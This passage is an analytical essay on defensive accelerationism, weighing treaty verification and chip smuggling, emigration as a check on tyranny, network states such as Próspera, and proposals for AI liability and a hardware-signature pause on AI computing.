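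Better records help inspectors only a little. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose a "warhead passport". Whenever a country moved or dismantled a warhead, it would publish a code that locks in the new record without revealing it, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeyed the treaty. The other side could later ask to see selected records, and the country couldn't rewrite them. Researchers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

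A warhead that never entered the system would have no passport. Perry and Zhukov reply that governments have strong reasons to keep one accurate inventory, because a false one could lead them to lose track of a weapon. Spies and satellites might also notice a discrepancy. We should therefore expect fewer hidden warheads, but a government that wanted to hide fifty could probably keep a second inventory.

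In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order while thousands of people worked on a bomb elsewhere. In 1997, the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to some undeclared places, but only in countries that accept it.

Careful inspection of declared sites can sometimes expose undeclared activity, but it may not get inspectors into other suspected sites. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis of inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

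Chips leave fewer chemical traces than plutonium, so inspectors would have to rely more on counting them. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading supercomputers. Monitoring every declared data center would miss a secret one built with smuggled chips. This is probably the most serious gap in the proposals for AI, because it already exists and better cryptography can't close it.

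### Who decides what counts as a violation?

Even a perfectly private inspection can only check compliance with the rules people have chosen. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an AI agreement must specify how much computing power makes a violation possible and which types of chips to track. Their analysis leaves out consumer chips. If an agreement also exempted them and developers learned to train dangerous models on gaming computers, inspectors could verify full compliance while the danger grew.

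Trask and colleagues warn that the same tools could enforce a bad flow of information as precisely as a good one. A government could adapt the method behind SecureDNA to compare people's private messages with an encoded list of banned phrases. Nobody would read the messages that didn't match, but the police would still get the names of dissidents. Because the list would be secret, citizens couldn't check whether it contained bomb-making instructions or opposition slogans.

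For this reason, input privacy alone does not protect the people under surveillance. They also need some control over the rules, for example through a court or an opposition party that holds part of the key. This safeguard would fail in a dictatorship, because the ruler would control everyone who holds a part.

### Why would a well-defended state let inspectors in?

Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025, and a state with better defenses could refuse inspections with less to fear. The objection to strong defenses depends on the assumption that such a state would usually refuse because inspections would expose its other secrets.

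Strong defenses could also make inspections less dangerous. Perry and Zhukov discuss what the political scientist Jane Vaynman calls the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the access needed to catch cheating also reveals military secrets. A list of a country's laboratories could help an enemy bomb them, but the country risks less by handing it over if air defenses or deep tunnels would protect the laboratories anyway. This helps only with secrets about location. A weapon's design is just as sensitive however well the country is defended, and zero-knowledge tests are most useful for protecting designs.

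Brazil shows that a country may accept inspections if it can keep its technology hidden. In 1991, Brazil and Argentina, which had both worked on enrichment in secret, agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. In 2004, Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying it had to protect its designs. Under a compromise, panels hid the centrifuges while inspectors checked the pipes and the uranium going in and out, a form of structured transparency that needed no cryptography. But Brazil had good reasons to agree, since it had no serious enemy next door and wanted to sell nuclear fuel.

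Inspections that protect secrets also make a refusal more suspicious. Suppose 20 percent of governments are hiding a weapons program and all of them refuse inspection. If inspections expose valuable secrets and half of the innocent governments refuse too, a government that refuses has a one in three chance of being guilty. If better methods protect those secrets and only 5 percent of innocent governments refuse, that chance rises to 83 percent. In practice, some guilty governments would accept inspection and hide the work at an undeclared site, so a refusal would be more informative than an acceptance.

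Other countries still have to respond to a refusal to allow inspections. If they can't bomb the site, they can withhold trade, loans or advanced chips. These penalties work best against a country that needs foreign suppliers and has a lot of trade to lose, and less well against one that makes its own chips or is already under heavy sanctions.

The greatest powers may respond best to an offer of equal access. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification can give each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments on AI safety. There is a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases. The Soviet Union had treated most inspection proposals as spying for decades, and its nuclear arsenal already made an invasion very unlikely, but it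 agreed because it wanted American missiles out of Europe. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gates. No treaty gave them the right to enter Biopreparat's bioweapons laboratories, which continued their work during those years.

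## Can a right to leave replace the power to overthrow a government?

A right to leave can partly replace the power to overthrow a government, provided that another country admits the people who leave and the ruler can't close the border. One argument against strong defenses is that they could make a tyranny impossible to remove. Such a tyranny does far less harm if its subjects can leave, because it may last forever but will rule only the people who are willing to stay.

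### How leaving limits what a ruler can do

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing company, party or country can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). He worried that easy exit weakens voice, because people who can simply move away have little reason to get into trouble by speaking up. He added that people who moved soon "couldn't care less" about the communities they had left.

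In 1956, another economist, Charles Tiebout, had given leaving a more hopeful role. In his model, towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, and each household moves to the town it likes best, so a badly run town loses residents even if nobody there protests. The model assumes that households have many towns to choose from, are well informed and aren't tied to a particular job. This roughly describes American suburbs, but people in a dictatorship rarely have any of those advantages.

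Philosophers have used the same idea to ask what a community may do to its members. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a framework in which anyone may start or leave a community. A community could ban private property or impose a strict religion, as long as its members were free to leave. Chandran Kukathas defends a similar view in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton 2021) explains the metaphor in Kukathas's title, in which society is a sea and its associations are islands that set and enforce their own rules. People who won't comply leave or are excluded.

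Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) describes the philosopher Michael Otsuka's imagined archipelago, which has more good islands than anyone needs, where travel is fast and cheap and anybody can settle an empty island. He suggests that if people really had such options, we should accept even a hierarchical society as legitimate, because its members chose it.

If anyone can leave, the harm done by a government that nobody can remove may be limited to roughly what leaving would cost each person. Suppose that moving abroad would cost a young engineer the equivalent of one year's income and an elderly farmer the equivalent of ten. The ruler can then make the engineer worse off by up to one year's income before he leaves, and the farmer by up to ten. A prisoner can't leave, so this limit doesn't protect him. A ruler who can tell these people apart therefore has a reason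 to treat the engineer well and the farmer badly.

A ruler might also make leaving harder. In Gehlbach's formal game based on Hirschman's argument, leaders can prevent departures by choosing better policies or by suppressing exit. Suppose each departure costs the government 10, and spending 4 on better treatment would keep the person at home. The government gains 6 by spending the money, and an organized public could demand a share of that gain. But if a wall costs only 1 per person, the government gains 9 by building it.

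### East Germany

East Germany's leaders began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961, after about 3.5 million people had left since the end of the Second World War, or one for every five who remained. Many of those who left were young and skilled.

| Period | Departures per year | How most people left |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 to August 1961 | about 216,000 on average | on foot across the border, and later through West Berlin |
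| August 1961 to 1988 | about 20,000 on average | official permits, third countries or West German payments |
| 1989 | about 340,000 | through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, then over the open border |

The Wall and the fences along the rest of the border cut departures by about 90 percent. Illegal crossings of the fortified border fell even further, to around 2,300 a year for the rest of the 1960s. The regime lasted another 28 years. Open exit had clearly hurt it by taking away workers it needed, but it closed the border instead of becoming democratic because that was easier.

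East Germany needed help from other communist countries to keep its people in. Its citizens could travel to those countries and try to cross to the West from there, and local border guards shot about fifty who tried. In May 1989, Hungary began taking down the fence on its border with Austria. On September 11, it let East Germans through, and tens of thousands left within weeks.

In his 1993 essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman revised his view of how exit and voice interact. For most of East Germany's history, fleeing had been an alternative to protesting. In 1989, mass flight and mass demonstrations together brought the regime down. Some demonstrators in Leipzig shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". Everyone who stayed could see how many of their neighbors had given up on the system, and the government couldn't plausibly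 blame a few troublemakers.

Departures don't always help protesters this much. Pfaff (2006) argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that when people leave, those who stay learn how widespread discontent is, but they also lose friends and colleagues who might have organized a protest with them. A moderate outflow can therefore help a movement more than a very large one.

East Germany is also close to the best case for exit. West Germany treated every East German as a citizen, gave new arrivals practical help and shared their language. Few people fleeing other dictatorships have had a neighboring country that offered as much.

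### Cuba and North Korea

In Cuba, emigration may have helped the government survive. On August 5, 1994, crowds in Havana held the largest protest since the revolution. Fidel Castro soon told the coast guard to let people leave, and about 35,000 left on rafts and small boats within weeks. Larger protests broke out across the country in July 2021. That November, Nicaragua's government, which was friendly to Cuba's, dropped its visa requirement for Cubans, which opened a land route north. Over the next two years, more than 400,000 of Cuba's roughly 11 million people reached the United States.

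People angry enough to protest are probably also more likely to leave. If 100 people in a town of 1,000 would join a demonstration and 50 of them emigrate, the share of willing protesters falls from 10 percent to about 5. The Cuban protests faded partly because of emigration, but also because courts sent hundreds of demonstrators to prison after July 2021. The departures eased pressure on the government, but it also lost doctors, teachers and young workers.

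North Korea has largely stopped its people from leaving. About 34,000 have reached the South since the 1990s, roughly one for every 760 people still in the country. South Korea regards them as its own citizens, so admission isn't the main obstacle. They usually have to escape through China, which sends back those it catches, and North Korea punishes them when they return. After North Korea sealed its border with China during the pandemic, arrivals in the South fell from about 1,000 in 2019 to 63 in 2021. North Korea closed that border almost completely despite being very poor, and because it has nuclear weapons, no outsider could safely force it to reopen the border.

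### Who would admit the people who leave?

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but no general right to settle in another. In July 1938, when the Nazi government was still pressing Jews to emigrate, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss the refugees. Almost none of the countries offered to admit more. Many Jews who would have left were still in Germany when the government banned emigration in 1941.

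In *What do I think about network states?*, Buterin (2022) considers exit a more humane remedy for oppression than sanctions or invasion. If people could leave in groups, they wouldn't have to give up their friends and livelihoods. And if outsiders were wrong about how oppressive a government was, people would stay, and nobody would have starved or died in an air raid. But he concludes that the plan fails because "nobody is there to take them". Wealthy Chinese can buy a second passport, but most of the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, can't. He sees no solution except ordinary political campaigning for easier immigration.

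Buterin later proposed a partial solution in *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*. A community could apply to a government for a fixed number of places, and officials would check the community's reputation instead of judging every applicant separately. Each person could list acceptable destinations and commit to any that enough other people also chose, so nobody would have to move first and alone. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (Buterin, 2025), he imagines communities submitting lists of 100 to 1,000 people whom the host would admit automatically.

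This could help dissidents with professional skills and organized friends, but it would do much less for large populations fleeing together. About a million Rohingya live in camps in Bangladesh, so even at 1,000 people per list, they would need about 1,000 willing communities. A community that wanted to protect its reputation would also have a reason to leave out anyone who might look like a burden.

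A refuge must also be safe from the government people are fleeing. Buterin quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who argued after Russia invaded Ukraine that moving to Singapore or Estonia won't help if a great power can take over those countries too. Strong defenses are a good answer to this objection, because a tyrant couldn't follow his former subjects into a small country that is very hard to conquer.

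Somebody still has to run those defenses. Buterin worries that societies that value freedom might come to treat leaving as the main way to protect it, and be overrun by centralized states that demand unconditional loyalty. Ukrainians who wanted to keep their country needed people to stay and fight.

### Is a formal right to leave enough?

Kukathas thinks people can be free to leave a group even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. He doesn't require the group to teach its members about other ways of life or to make leaving easy, though he accepts that members need a wider society to go to. Susan Moller Okin objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that such a right may be useless to the people who need it most. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn from childhood that their role is to obey. By the time a woman is old enough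 to leave, she may have no money, no job and no clear idea of how she would live elsewhere.

Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect people's consciences but argue that his theory doesn't protect them adequately. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, acknowledges that the nature and scope of the right to leave depend on the group, the surrounding society and the person's status. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* proposes narrow exit rights together with "entrance paths" into the wider society, which might include adult education or temporary housing. The proposal focuses on adults to respect how communities raise their children.

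Okin's objection is even more serious under a tyranny. If elders in a liberal country lock a woman in her house, she can call the police. A tyrant runs the police, so people may lack even the formal right to leave that Kukathas relies on. He may also control every school and newspaper, which would put most of the population in the same position as the girls Okin describes.

Children can't use a right to leave by themselves. Nozick acknowledged this and said that somebody must make sure they learn about the alternatives, but a tyrant has no reason to do so. Even someone who leaves at 18 will have spent their childhood under the regime, without the limit on harm that protects an engineer.

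Prisoners need somebody else to get them out. From 1963 to 1989, West Germany bought the freedom of more than 33,000 East German political prisoners, at an average price of roughly 100,000 marks. This benefited those people enormously, but it also gave the East German government, which was short of Western currency, a reason to arrest more.

Rulers can also keep the border open but punish people for leaving. The Soviet Union introduced a "diploma tax" in 1972, which required educated emigrants, most of them Jews, to pay up to several years' wages. Cuba bars doctors who abandon a government mission abroad from returning for eight years, so a doctor may have to choose between leaving and seeing her children. After many people left Hong Kong for Britain, officials refused to let them withdraw their pensions early, and police questioned relatives of activists who had gone into exile. Penalties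 like these make people put up with more mistreatment before they leave.

### What have network states offered so far?

Some technologists want to create new places for people to move to. Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur, popularized the network state, an online community that buys land around the world and eventually seeks diplomatic recognition. Buterin likes the idea of many small societies with different rules, but he fears that it will mainly serve people who are rich enough to move and whom those societies want to admit.

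The projects so far support this fear. Buterin's experiment, Zuzalu, brought about 200 people to Montenegro for two months in 2023. Srinivasan opened Network School in a hotel in southern Malaysia in 2024. It grew from 128 participants to several hundred at a time, according to CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026). Places there started at about $1,500 a month, more than most people in poor dictatorships earn.

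In July 2026, Malaysia's immigration authorities investigated reports that Israelis had entered the country on other passports to attend Balaji Srinivasan's school. *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (Ang, 2026) recounts that the authorities found no evidence of passport violations, but the local council still revoked the school's business license, citing breaches of its licensing conditions. The next day, Srinivasan signed a memorandum with Kazakhstan for a new campus. His participants could move to another host country, but they had no power to stay in Malaysia, and Kazakhstan's citizens have few political freedoms.

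Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has much more legal independence. Honduras allowed a few special zones to set many of their own rules under 50-year concessions. But in September 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the zones' legal basis, according to Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024). Próspera ZEDE, the zone's governing body, says the ruling can't apply to it retroactively and that a trade treaty guarantees its legal framework for 50 years.

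The treaty has given Próspera's investors leverage. They are claiming $10.8 billion from Honduras, and Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* quotes a fear that paying the claim would "break a state". The previous government withdrew from ICSID, the World Bank body that hears such claims, but President Nasry Asfura signed its convention again in March 2026, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). In July, his government signed an agreement recognizing Próspera as an intermediary with foreign investors.

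Even so, Próspera's position is insecure. In September 2026, the state's chief lawyer filed a criminal complaint accusing Próspera's executives of treason and usurping public functions (Quintero, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, 2026). Próspera responded by proposing talks (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). That month, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) still described the special zones as legally void.

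Many Hondurans have good reasons to object to the zone. Pineda (2026), in *Próspera*, calls it a private enclave that gives privileges to rich investors while millions lack basic services, and warns that it will promote projects on the land of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people, without consulting them. A refuge that its neighbors resent is more likely to lose its protection when the government changes.

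When Buterin visited Próspera, it had about 100 residents. Its charter would let residents vote to change its system of government once there were 100,000. Until then, the main option for people who dislike how the founders run the place is to leave. Buterin wants residents to gain more influence gradually as such communities grow.

New communities could also make hidden weapons work easier. If every zone sets its own safety rules, a researcher can move from a country that forbids a dangerous experiment to a zone that allows it. Buterin sees this risk and thinks such zones should never have complete sovereignty. The right to leave therefore shouldn't exempt anyone from agreements on dangerous technology.

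### Who can keep the border open?

Nozick relied on a central authority to enforce the right to leave. No such authority stands above states, and strong defenses would make it harder for anyone to take on that role. A government that fears no invasion can close its border without risking its territory, so outsiders would need to offer or withhold something else it wants to get it to let people leave.

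Money helped loosen East Germany's border controls. In 1983, West German banks lent the country a billion marks, guaranteed by their government. By the end of 1984, East Germany had removed the automatic guns from its border fence, and it let about 41,000 people leave that year, up from about 11,000 the year before. No Western army could have forced those changes without risking a nuclear war. But even though East Germany badly needed the loan, it kept the Wall.

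American trade pressure on the Soviet Union had mixed results. In response to the diploma tax, members of Congress proposed denying normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government stopped collecting the tax in 1973, while Congress was still debating. The proposal, known as the Jackson-Vanik amendment, became law in January 1975, and Moscow then rejected the trade agreement it was attached to. About 35,000 Jews left in 1973, but about 13,000 in 1975. Under the same law, the number rose to 51,000 in 1979, fell below 1,000 in 1986 and passed 70,000 in 1989. Emigration seems to have followed overall relations with Washington more closely than the trade penalty.

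Outsiders can also offer recognition in exchange for promises to let people leave. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western governments accepted that nobody should change Europe's borders by force, a commitment Moscow had wanted for years. In return, the communist governments promised to deal favorably with requests to join relatives abroad. The agreement had no court or penalties to enforce it, and East Germany kept refusing many applications. Still, thousands of its citizens cited the promise when they applied to leave, and Western diplomats could raise their cases at follow-up meetings.

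The West had less to bargain with once it had accepted the borders. The same problem would arise if a government obtained nearly unbeatable defenses. It might agree to open its borders while it still needed foreign equipment or recognition, then close them once it was secure. Outsiders would do better to give the benefits in installments, or to insist on arrangements that the government can't cancel alone.

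Hong Kong shows that an arrangement is more likely to last when the government people want to escape can't revoke it. In 1984, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms for 50 years after the 1997 handover. Britain couldn't enforce the promise against a nuclear power, and China imposed a harsh security law in 2020. But before the handover, Britain had also given many residents a form of British nationality that didn't include the right to live in Britain. In January 2021, Britain began letting these people and their families settle there, and more than 150,000 moved over the next four years. China said it would no longer recognize their British passports, but it couldn't revoke Britain's decision to admit them.

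A promise by other countries to admit people who leave solves part of the problem, but the ruler can still stop them at the airport. To discourage that, a government could deposit money abroad that it would forfeit if it closed the border. But governments sometimes accept enormous losses. Russia continued its war in Ukraine after Western countries froze about $300 billion of its reserves in 2022.

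Outsiders may also need less leverage to open a border if machines replace most workers. East Germany built its wall because it needed the people who were leaving. A ruler whose machines grow the food and guard him would lose little if his subjects left, so outsiders might persuade him to let them go for fairly little in return, unless he feared what they would do or reveal abroad. But the threat of leaving would no longer give him a reason to treat anyone well. An open border also would not help citizens whom a future regime had designed to be loyal, since they would never want to leave.

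## How does defensive accelerationism answer, and does the answer hold?

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) has a good answer to the worry about tyrants and a weaker one to the worry about hidden weapons. Buterin wants to speed up only the defenses that small groups can run, such as air filters, open vaccines and secure software, which help a ruler much less than missile shields and bunkers do. But if someone secretly builds a weapon that the defenses he favors can't stop, d/acc offers little beyond a plan for pausing AI, which a secret military facility could evade.

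### Can a technology's design keep rulers from using it?

Buterin explains d/acc by describing what goes wrong without one of its parts. Decentralized technology without defense leaves everyone exposed to attack. Slowing all technology down fails because whoever cheats gets ahead. Centralized defense fails because the center is often the source of the danger. His example is Covid-19, in which major governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the pandemic (scientists still disagree about its origin) and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

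He therefore favors defenses that don't give a central authority more power. His model is the hills of Switzerland and Zomia rather than barons' castles. Rulers can use these defenses too, as secret police do with encrypted messaging, and no design can prevent this because a ministry can buy anything a household can.

But design can affect who gains more. An encrypted app that anyone can install for free helps dissidents more than armies, because armies already had coded radios and trusted couriers, while most dissidents had nothing comparable.

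The size of the group that can run a technology is an imperfect guide to who benefits from it. Facial-recognition software seems to pass Buterin's test because one person can run it on a laptop, but it becomes powerful only with thousands of cameras, a database of faces and officers to make arrests, all of which governments have. A better test would be what else a user needs to benefit from the tool.

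Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, doubts that ordinary people control even open-source tools. In principle he can modify his browser, but in practice he has to take what its makers give him. This matters because a government that can't pressure millions of households may be able to pressure a few companies. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users after the British government reportedly demanded access to encrypted data. Open code is a partial remedy, because a few independent experts can find a hidden weakness and warn everyone else.

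Funding is another problem. Nielsen points out that markets undersupply safety, and that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin acknowledges that avoiding central control makes it harder to run a profitable business, and he wants new ways to fund such work publicly. If governments pay for most of it, they will also have a say in the design.

### Do vaccines and secure software keep dictators in power?

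Like any government, a dictatorship benefits from healthy workers and reliable computers. In 1959, Soviet doctors gave millions of people a polio vaccine that the American scientist Albert Sabin had developed. This may have made the Soviet government slightly more popular, but counting that against the vaccine would mean accepting paralyzed children in the hope that their parents would revolt.

Disease can also give officials an excuse for control. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid-19 health codes of some bank customers red, which stopped them from traveling to protest about their frozen savings. Better vaccines and cleaner air would have made the health-code system harder to justify.

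Secure software is a harder case, because hackers sometimes expose abuses. In August 2021, a group released security-camera footage from Iran's Evin prison that showed guards beating prisoners. Better security might have kept that footage secret, but it would also protect dissidents' phones from government spyware. Secure software probably helps subjects more than rulers, because a government can imprison the people it hacks, and hackers who embarrass a government usually can't remove it. Nobody has measured the difference, though.

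Buterin has also promoted tools aimed more directly at tyranny. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Says Crypto Should Defend Privacy Rights as US Iran War Looms* (2026) describes his post about surveillance in Iran, which called for better privacy tools and a basic internet connection, about 1 megabit per second, that no state controls. These would be subject's shields and would answer the objection much better than vaccines do, though they are also the tools a dictator will try hardest to jam, ban or seize.

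### Why Buterin is wary of weapons

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin considered whether to use military technology to make every island impossible to attack. He thought this might be good but warned about unintended consequences. For example, an engineer who starts building weapons because of the war in Ukraine might see armies use similar ones in Gaza a year later. Buterin is also very skeptical of picking one country and trusting it to remain both good and dominant.

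He prefers to make societies harder to disrupt, for example with home solar power and local food production. He says most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains rather than blasts and radiation.

This is a good reply to anyone who fears that d/acc would give dictators missile shields, since Buterin isn't asking people to build them. But it weakens his historical argument. Swiss villagers kept armies out with mountains and pikes, and air filters couldn't have done that. Buterin notes that Ukraine, which has almost no navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. It used missiles and explosive drone boats. Without such weapons, d/acc can't do much to protect a small democracy from invasion, but if it includes them, dictators can buy or copy them.

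Companies may also adopt the d/acc label without changing much of what they do. Buterin says that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, they change perhaps 10 percent of what they do and redescribe the other 90 percent as part of his vision. A maker of missile shields could easily do the same with d/acc.

### Is a world of easy attack worse?

Buterin argues against leaving things as they are because he thinks easy attack probably ends in catastrophe or in the permanent rule of a protector. A model of war in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) gives his preference for defense some support. In the model, two states choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. As attacking gets easier, the states first become worse off and then somewhat better off again.

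States do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and fairly small. The worst case is in between, where states need expensive armies to deter each other and wars are long and destructive. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

| Balance | Cost of arms | Chance of war | Cost of a war | Expected total cost |
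|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large defensive advantage | 2 | 1% | 50 | 2.5 |
| Moderate offensive advantage | 10 | 20% | 60 | 22 |
| Large offensive advantage | 4 | 60% | 15 | 13 |

The model supports Buterin's goal but suggests that partial progress toward it could be dangerous. If attackers now have a large advantage, a program that gets only halfway could raise the expected cost from 13 to 22. This danger applies to rival armies, which may fight longer wars as defenses improve, but not to a lone terrorist with a virus, who wouldn't respond to better air filters that way.

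The model also measures the welfare of states, not of the people in them. If better defenses save a dictator 8 units of military spending, his state is 8 units better off in the model whether he cuts taxes or hires more secret police. So the result supports Buterin's claim about safety but not his claim about freedom.

Bressler and colleagues' historical examples include the warring-states periods of China and Japan. Both ended with one ruler in control, which fits Buterin's prediction, but neither ruler's dynasty was permanent. The Qin state conquered its last Chinese rival in 221 BC and collapsed about fifteen years later. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled for more than 250 years. Nuclear weapons fit the prediction less well. Almost nothing can stop a large missile attack, yet in eighty years no single protector has taken over the world, because several states can retaliate. Such deterrence would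 be much harder to maintain if thousands of groups had these weapons and nobody could tell who had used one.

### Should we rely on diplomacy instead?

The Course Correct criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the idea that safety depends mainly on speeding up defensive technology. It compares this to the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War, when leaders believed that new weapons would make attacks quick and decisive. It warns that people may now trust defense too much and neglect alliances, investigations and the ability to neutralize threats. It also argues that a technology's effect depends mostly on relations between states.

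The criticism is strongest against walls and missile shields. Countryland's walls made a biological attack more attractive, but air filters in its buildings would have had the opposite effect, because fewer people would have caught the disease.

If only one country had filters, it could be less afraid to release a pathogen, as with secret vaccination. That is a good strategic reason for Buterin to insist on open designs that anyone can copy.

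The Course Correct accepts that some defensive acceleration is very promising, especially in biotechnology. Buterin doesn't rely on defensive technology alone, since his plan for AI needs international cooperation. Their disagreement is therefore largely about priorities. Diplomacy can also fail, as it did when the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat shortly after signing a treaty banning biological weapons. Vaccines and filters would still help if a government broke such a treaty.

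### What if one cheap weapon has no defense?

Other critics think d/acc will fail because attacking will be too easy. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that advanced AI could let people design cheap weapons capable of destroying civilization, and that more people will be able to do this as AI gets cheaper to train. A defender has to prepare for every such weapon because an attacker needs only one that works. Launching two pandemics at once, for example, is much cheaper than preparing for several.

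Better AI for defenders may not fix this. As *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out, even a very capable AI for predicting protein shapes might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a similar objection to Buterin's original essay. He expects AI to speed up every field of research, and even one field that favors attackers could be enough for disaster.

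Buterin replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that strong defense in one field can make up for weak defense in another. He noted that cannons defeated castles, but said it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than it did a thousand years ago.

His reply works when two defenses can stop the same threat. Suppose AI leads to ten new kinds of weapon and defenders have a 90 percent chance of coping with each. Their chance of coping with all ten is only 35 percent. If a second, independent defense is just as good against each weapon, that chance rises to about 90 percent. An air filter might be such a second defense against a plague when there is no vaccine, but encryption would not help.

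*Would concentration of power be bad* also asserts that spending on defense must grow exponentially as threats multiply, while attackers' spending grows only linearly. It gives no model for this, and the claim may not hold for some kinds of conflict, such as ground invasions and cyberattacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of these two in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* In both cases, when both sides invested more, the attacker benefited if investment was low, but the defender benefited if it was high.

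Suppose a program has ten security flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally likely to find each one. The attacker gets in by finding any flaw the defender missed.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides get better tools, the attacker benefits first, but the defender later benefits much more because it eventually fixes every flaw. That may not be possible in biology, since a vaccine against every known virus could still fail against a new one.

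Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", weapons that could threaten civilization and would be trivially easy to make if people knew how. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist, and a good start if they do, though it doesn't address how to avoid discovering them. That is a serious gap, but giving a few governments a monopoly on advanced AI wouldn't necessarily fill it. If anyone could follow a recipe in a garage, those governments would also need to monitor private property everywhere.

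### Liability and a weekly signature

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that d/acc makes sense if powerful AI is fifty years away, but that it might be three years away, which is too soon for the defenses to be ready. So in his 2025 essay, he considered ways to slow down dangerous AI.

He would start with liability, making people pay for the harm their AI causes. He prefers to hold users liable because they decide how the AI is used, but he would include developers and companies that offer AI services, since many users couldn't afford to pay. He also suggests holding owners liable for any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe.

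Suppose a laboratory could spend $10,000 on security and cut the yearly chance of a hijacking from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If it would be liable for $5 million in damage, its expected loss falls from $50,000 to $5,000, so the security is worth buying. If it would lose only its own $100,000 machine, its expected loss falls from $1,000 to $100, so it has little reason to buy the security. But no owner can pay more than it has, so liability gives a laboratory no more reason to prevent a pandemic that would kill millions than to prevent an accident that would bankrupt it. Liability also doesn't restrain militaries or dictators, as Buterin acknowledges.

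If he became convinced that stronger measures were necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. One way to do this would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a small trusted chip in all industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer computers.
2. Every week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. At least one of the bodies has no military ties.
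3. The trusted chip looks for all three signatures. If it finds them, the hardware runs for another week. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops.

The same signatures work for every machine, which makes it hard to grant exemptions. If the three bodies let one army's computers run, anyone else could copy the signatures. The bodies might try to send the signatures to that army secretly, so Buterin suggests the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain. He expects the nuisance of a weekly online check to discourage governments from extending the system to home computers.

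Requiring all three signatures gives each body a veto. Suppose each has a 70 percent chance of recognizing a real emergency and refusing to sign. The chance that at least one refuses and forces a shutdown is 97 percent. If the hardware needed only two signatures, two bodies would have to refuse, and the chance of a shutdown would fall to 78 percent. But letting one body force a shutdown makes mistakes and blackmail easier. If each body has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown is about 6 percent per year with three required signatures and about 0.1 percent with two.

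In the interview, Buterin had warned that people would try to seize any mechanism powerful enough to pause AI and use it for their own ends. His design makes favoritism difficult, but anyone who controlled one of the keys could still threaten to shut down the whole industry.

The pause could stop hardware in a secret military facility if the facility used chips with the lock. This is an advantage over inspections, because nobody would have to find the facility first.

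But a military could keep older chips without the lock, make its own chips or learn to break the lock. Buterin suggests random inspections, but these can't cover a site that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million advanced AI chips might escape even a thorough search. If one government held all of them, without locks, it would have about 5 percent of the world's total before the pause and nearly all the working ones during it. A pause meant to stop a runaway AI could therefore put the government that cheated far ahead of everyone else.

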